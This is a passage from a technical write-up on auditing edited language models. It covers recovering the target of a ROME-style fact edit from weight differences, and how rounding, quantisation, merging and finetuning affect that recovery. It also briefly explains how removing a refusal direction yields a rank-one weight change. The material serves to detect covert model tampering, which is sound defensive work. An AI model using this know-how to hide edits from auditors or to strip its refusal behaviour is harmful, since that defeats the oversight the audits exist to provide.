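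Rounding each entry separately spoils the exact rank. Suppose an edit should add this rank-one matrix to four weights near 0.03:

| Intended change | | Stored change | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 0 | 0.00012 |
| 0.00010 | 0.00016 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |

The second row of the intended matrix is twice the first, but in the stored matrix neither row is a multiple of the other, so its rank is two. A full-sized matrix could easily have thousands of nonzero singular values after a single edit.

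Published checkpoints show how common lost changes are. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compared bfloat16 checkpoints from before and after training and found a difference of zero in 48% of the entries for a model with about a billion parameters. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning or on people's preferences, the share ranged from 26% to 79%. Training usually makes many tiny adjustments, so the shares for fact edits could be quite different.

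Training can also recover from rounding if the program keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Small changes add up in that copy until they are large enough to show in the 16-bit version, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. When an editor adds ΔW once to bfloat16 weights, changes lost to rounding can't be recovered this way.

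Rounding probably doesn't prevent the auditor from finding the key, because the leading singular vectors pool information from millions of entries. Suppose a matrix of GPT-J's size has normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.03, and an edit should change every entry by 0.00002, up or down. After rounding, only the weights smaller than about 0.008 in magnitude would change, which is about a fifth of them. If the size of a weight is unrelated to the edit, the entries that change still follow the edit's pattern of signs. By a rough calculation, the leading singular value would be about twenty times the largest one produced by the rounding.

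This estimate is for an artificial case. Real edits have uneven entries, and an edit spread over several layers changes each one less. The auditor should therefore look for a sharp drop in the singular values instead of counting the nonzero ones. Rounding the base checkpoint to the same format before making test edits would show how large that drop usually is.

### Quantisation, merging and finetuning

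People often compress, merge or finetune a model after downloading it. Researchers have measured whether edits still work after some of these steps, but nobody seems to have measured whether an auditor can still recover the subject from the weights. Recovery can fail while the edit still works, or succeed after the edit has stopped working.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combined it with MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, using ten batches of 50 facts from zsRE. At 4 bits, the order of editing and quantising made only a slight difference. In the better order, edit success was about 0.93 with the quantisation method AWQ and 0.84 with GPTQ. Success fell most steeply between 4 and 2 bits. Order mattered much more for Wanda, a pruning method that sets some weights to zero. With a quarter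 of the weights removed, success was 0.95 in one order and 0.71 in the other. Pruning after editing was generally worse than pruning before it.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a similarly small loss for a method that makes a model forget chosen material. The method's average score on a forgetting benchmark fell from 0.770 to 0.762 when the model was quantized to 8 bits after unlearning. But the method works by training gates, so it is at best loosely comparable to a fact edit.

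Even if a model still gives the edited answer after 4-bit quantisation, subtracting the unquantised base weights may not reveal the edit. Four bits allow only 16 values within each group of weights. In the earlier example, those values would be about 0.01 apart, and the rounding errors alone would have a leading singular value of about 0.55, compared with 0.16 for the edit. The auditor should therefore quantise the base checkpoint with the same program and settings before subtracting, so that much of the error cancels. How well this works probably depends on the program, since GPTQ adjusts other weights to compensate for each rounding error.

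Merging an edited model with its own base by averaging their weights only scales the weight difference, as *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows for finetuned models. Halving ΔW leaves the directions of its row and column unchanged, so the auditor would find the same subject even if the weakened edit no longer changed the model's answer. Some merging methods keep only the largest entries of the difference, so ΔW would no longer be exactly rank one, much as after rounding. Merging with an unrelated finetuned model is harder to undo because it adds that model's changes too.

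Finetuning has the most evidence. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and finetuning method. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, but not ROME. The table shows the percentage of successful edits for 100 zsRE facts, before and after finetuning on commonsense questions.

| Editor and model | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
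|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

The results depend heavily on the model. Full finetuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. The paper's text describes a drop from 93.23% to 50.45% as the largest, but the table shows several larger drops.

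*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, after three types of finetuning, ROME and MEMIT edits had the lowest survival rates of the methods it compared. Facts the models had known before editing survived at a much higher rate, around 80%.

These figures are weak evidence about the weights. In one test, Cheng and colleagues finetuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not changed, and the share of successful edits fell from 96% to 72%. The edited matrices did not change, so subtracting the base weights would have revealed the same subjects as before finetuning.

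LoRA finetuning should also leave the key recoverable in principle. If it adds a change of rank 16 to the edited matrix, the total difference has rank 17, and the rows of ΔW·C normally still span a space that contains k∗. But the other 16 directions may lie close to the keys of many names, especially after multiplication by C, which magnifies directions common in ordinary text. Full finetuning changes the matrix in far more directions, and the edit would stand out only if it were large compared with those changes. Cheng and colleagues found that finetuning shifted the models' internal vectors more than editing did, which suggests the edit may not stand out.

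Finetuning also makes the models' answers harder to compare. When it erases an edit, the old object doesn't always return. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after finetuning the model answered "London". An auditor who compared only the base and final models would report London as the new object. Other edits failed at first but began to work after finetuning. An auditor should therefore ask for any intermediate checkpoints and subtract them in order.

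### Rank-one differences that are not fact edits

Suppose the difference does have rank one. This fits a ROME edit, but other common changes produce rank-one differences too.

One of them is the removal of a refusal direction. Some people look for a direction in a chat model's internal vectors that is active when the model refuses a request, and then stop the model from writing anything along it. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, each affected matrix W becomes W − uuᵀW. The difference is

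ΔW = −u(uᵀW)

which is a column times a row. The column is the refusal direction, and the row depends only on that direction and the matrix's own weights. No subject's key appears anywhere.

A rank-one LoRA adapter also adds a column times a row to the weight matrix, but training determines both. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 such adapters for their hidden-topic experiment.

| Source of the difference | Matrices it usually changes | Column | Row |
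|---|---|---|---|
| ROME edit | One feed-forward matrix | Value change for one subject | The subject's key, multiplied by C⁻¹ |
| Removal of a refusal direction | Most matrices that write to the internal vector | The same direction in every matrix | That direction multiplied by the matrix's own weights |
| Rank-one LoRA | Often many, in every layer | Learned, different in each matrix | Learned, with no C⁻¹ |

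The number of changed matrices is the easiest clue, since ROME changes only one. But someone could also train an adapter on one matrix or remove a direction from one layer, so an auditor who finds a single changed matrix should check further.

An auditor can easily confirm that an edit removed a direction by taking the column direction u from ΔW, computing −uuᵀW from the base checkpoint, and comparing the result with ΔW. If so, the two should be equal apart from rounding. A fact edit is extremely unlikely to pass this test.

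A LoRA has no such formula to check. In plain gradient descent, each training step adds a weighted sum of the training text's keys to the row, which usually starts from random values. The row shouldn't resemble any one subject's key if the text covers many subjects, but it might well resemble the Space Needle's key if nearly all the text concerns the Space Needle. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that someone used ROME, but would still identify the right subject, which is the auditor's main aim.

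### Why some subject always matches best

The matching procedure always returns a name, even when the weight difference comes from removing a refusal direction. Sun and colleagues' tests can't show how often this would be misleading, because every weight difference they used contained fact edits.

A score threshold is the obvious remedy. If the row were a random direction in GPT-J's key space, unrelated to the names, the highest of ten million absolute cosines would typically be about 0.04. A correct match for a single edit should score around 0.9, judging by the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* between keys for the same subject in differently worded prompts. Almost any threshold between these two values would work in this idealised case.

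The row of a real but unrelated adapter could have a fairly high cosine with thousands of names, because keys of different names share some directions and multiplying by C stretches the row towards the directions that ordinary text uses most. Several names with nearly equal top scores would be a warning sign, since a genuine edit should usually give one name a clearly higher score than the rest, apart from variants of that name.

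The auditor needs controls from the same base model, such as rank-one adapters trained on general text, edits that remove a few arbitrary directions, and ROME edits whose subjects are missing from the list of candidate names. Scoring each control against the full list shows how high a wrong name can score by chance, and the threshold should be above those scores.

The threshold should be strict if fact edits are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 rank-one differences, of which 20 are fact edits. A threshold that accepts 95% of the edits and only 2% of the other differences would produce 19 correct names and about 20 false ones. The auditor would then have to query both models about each name to find out which were correct.
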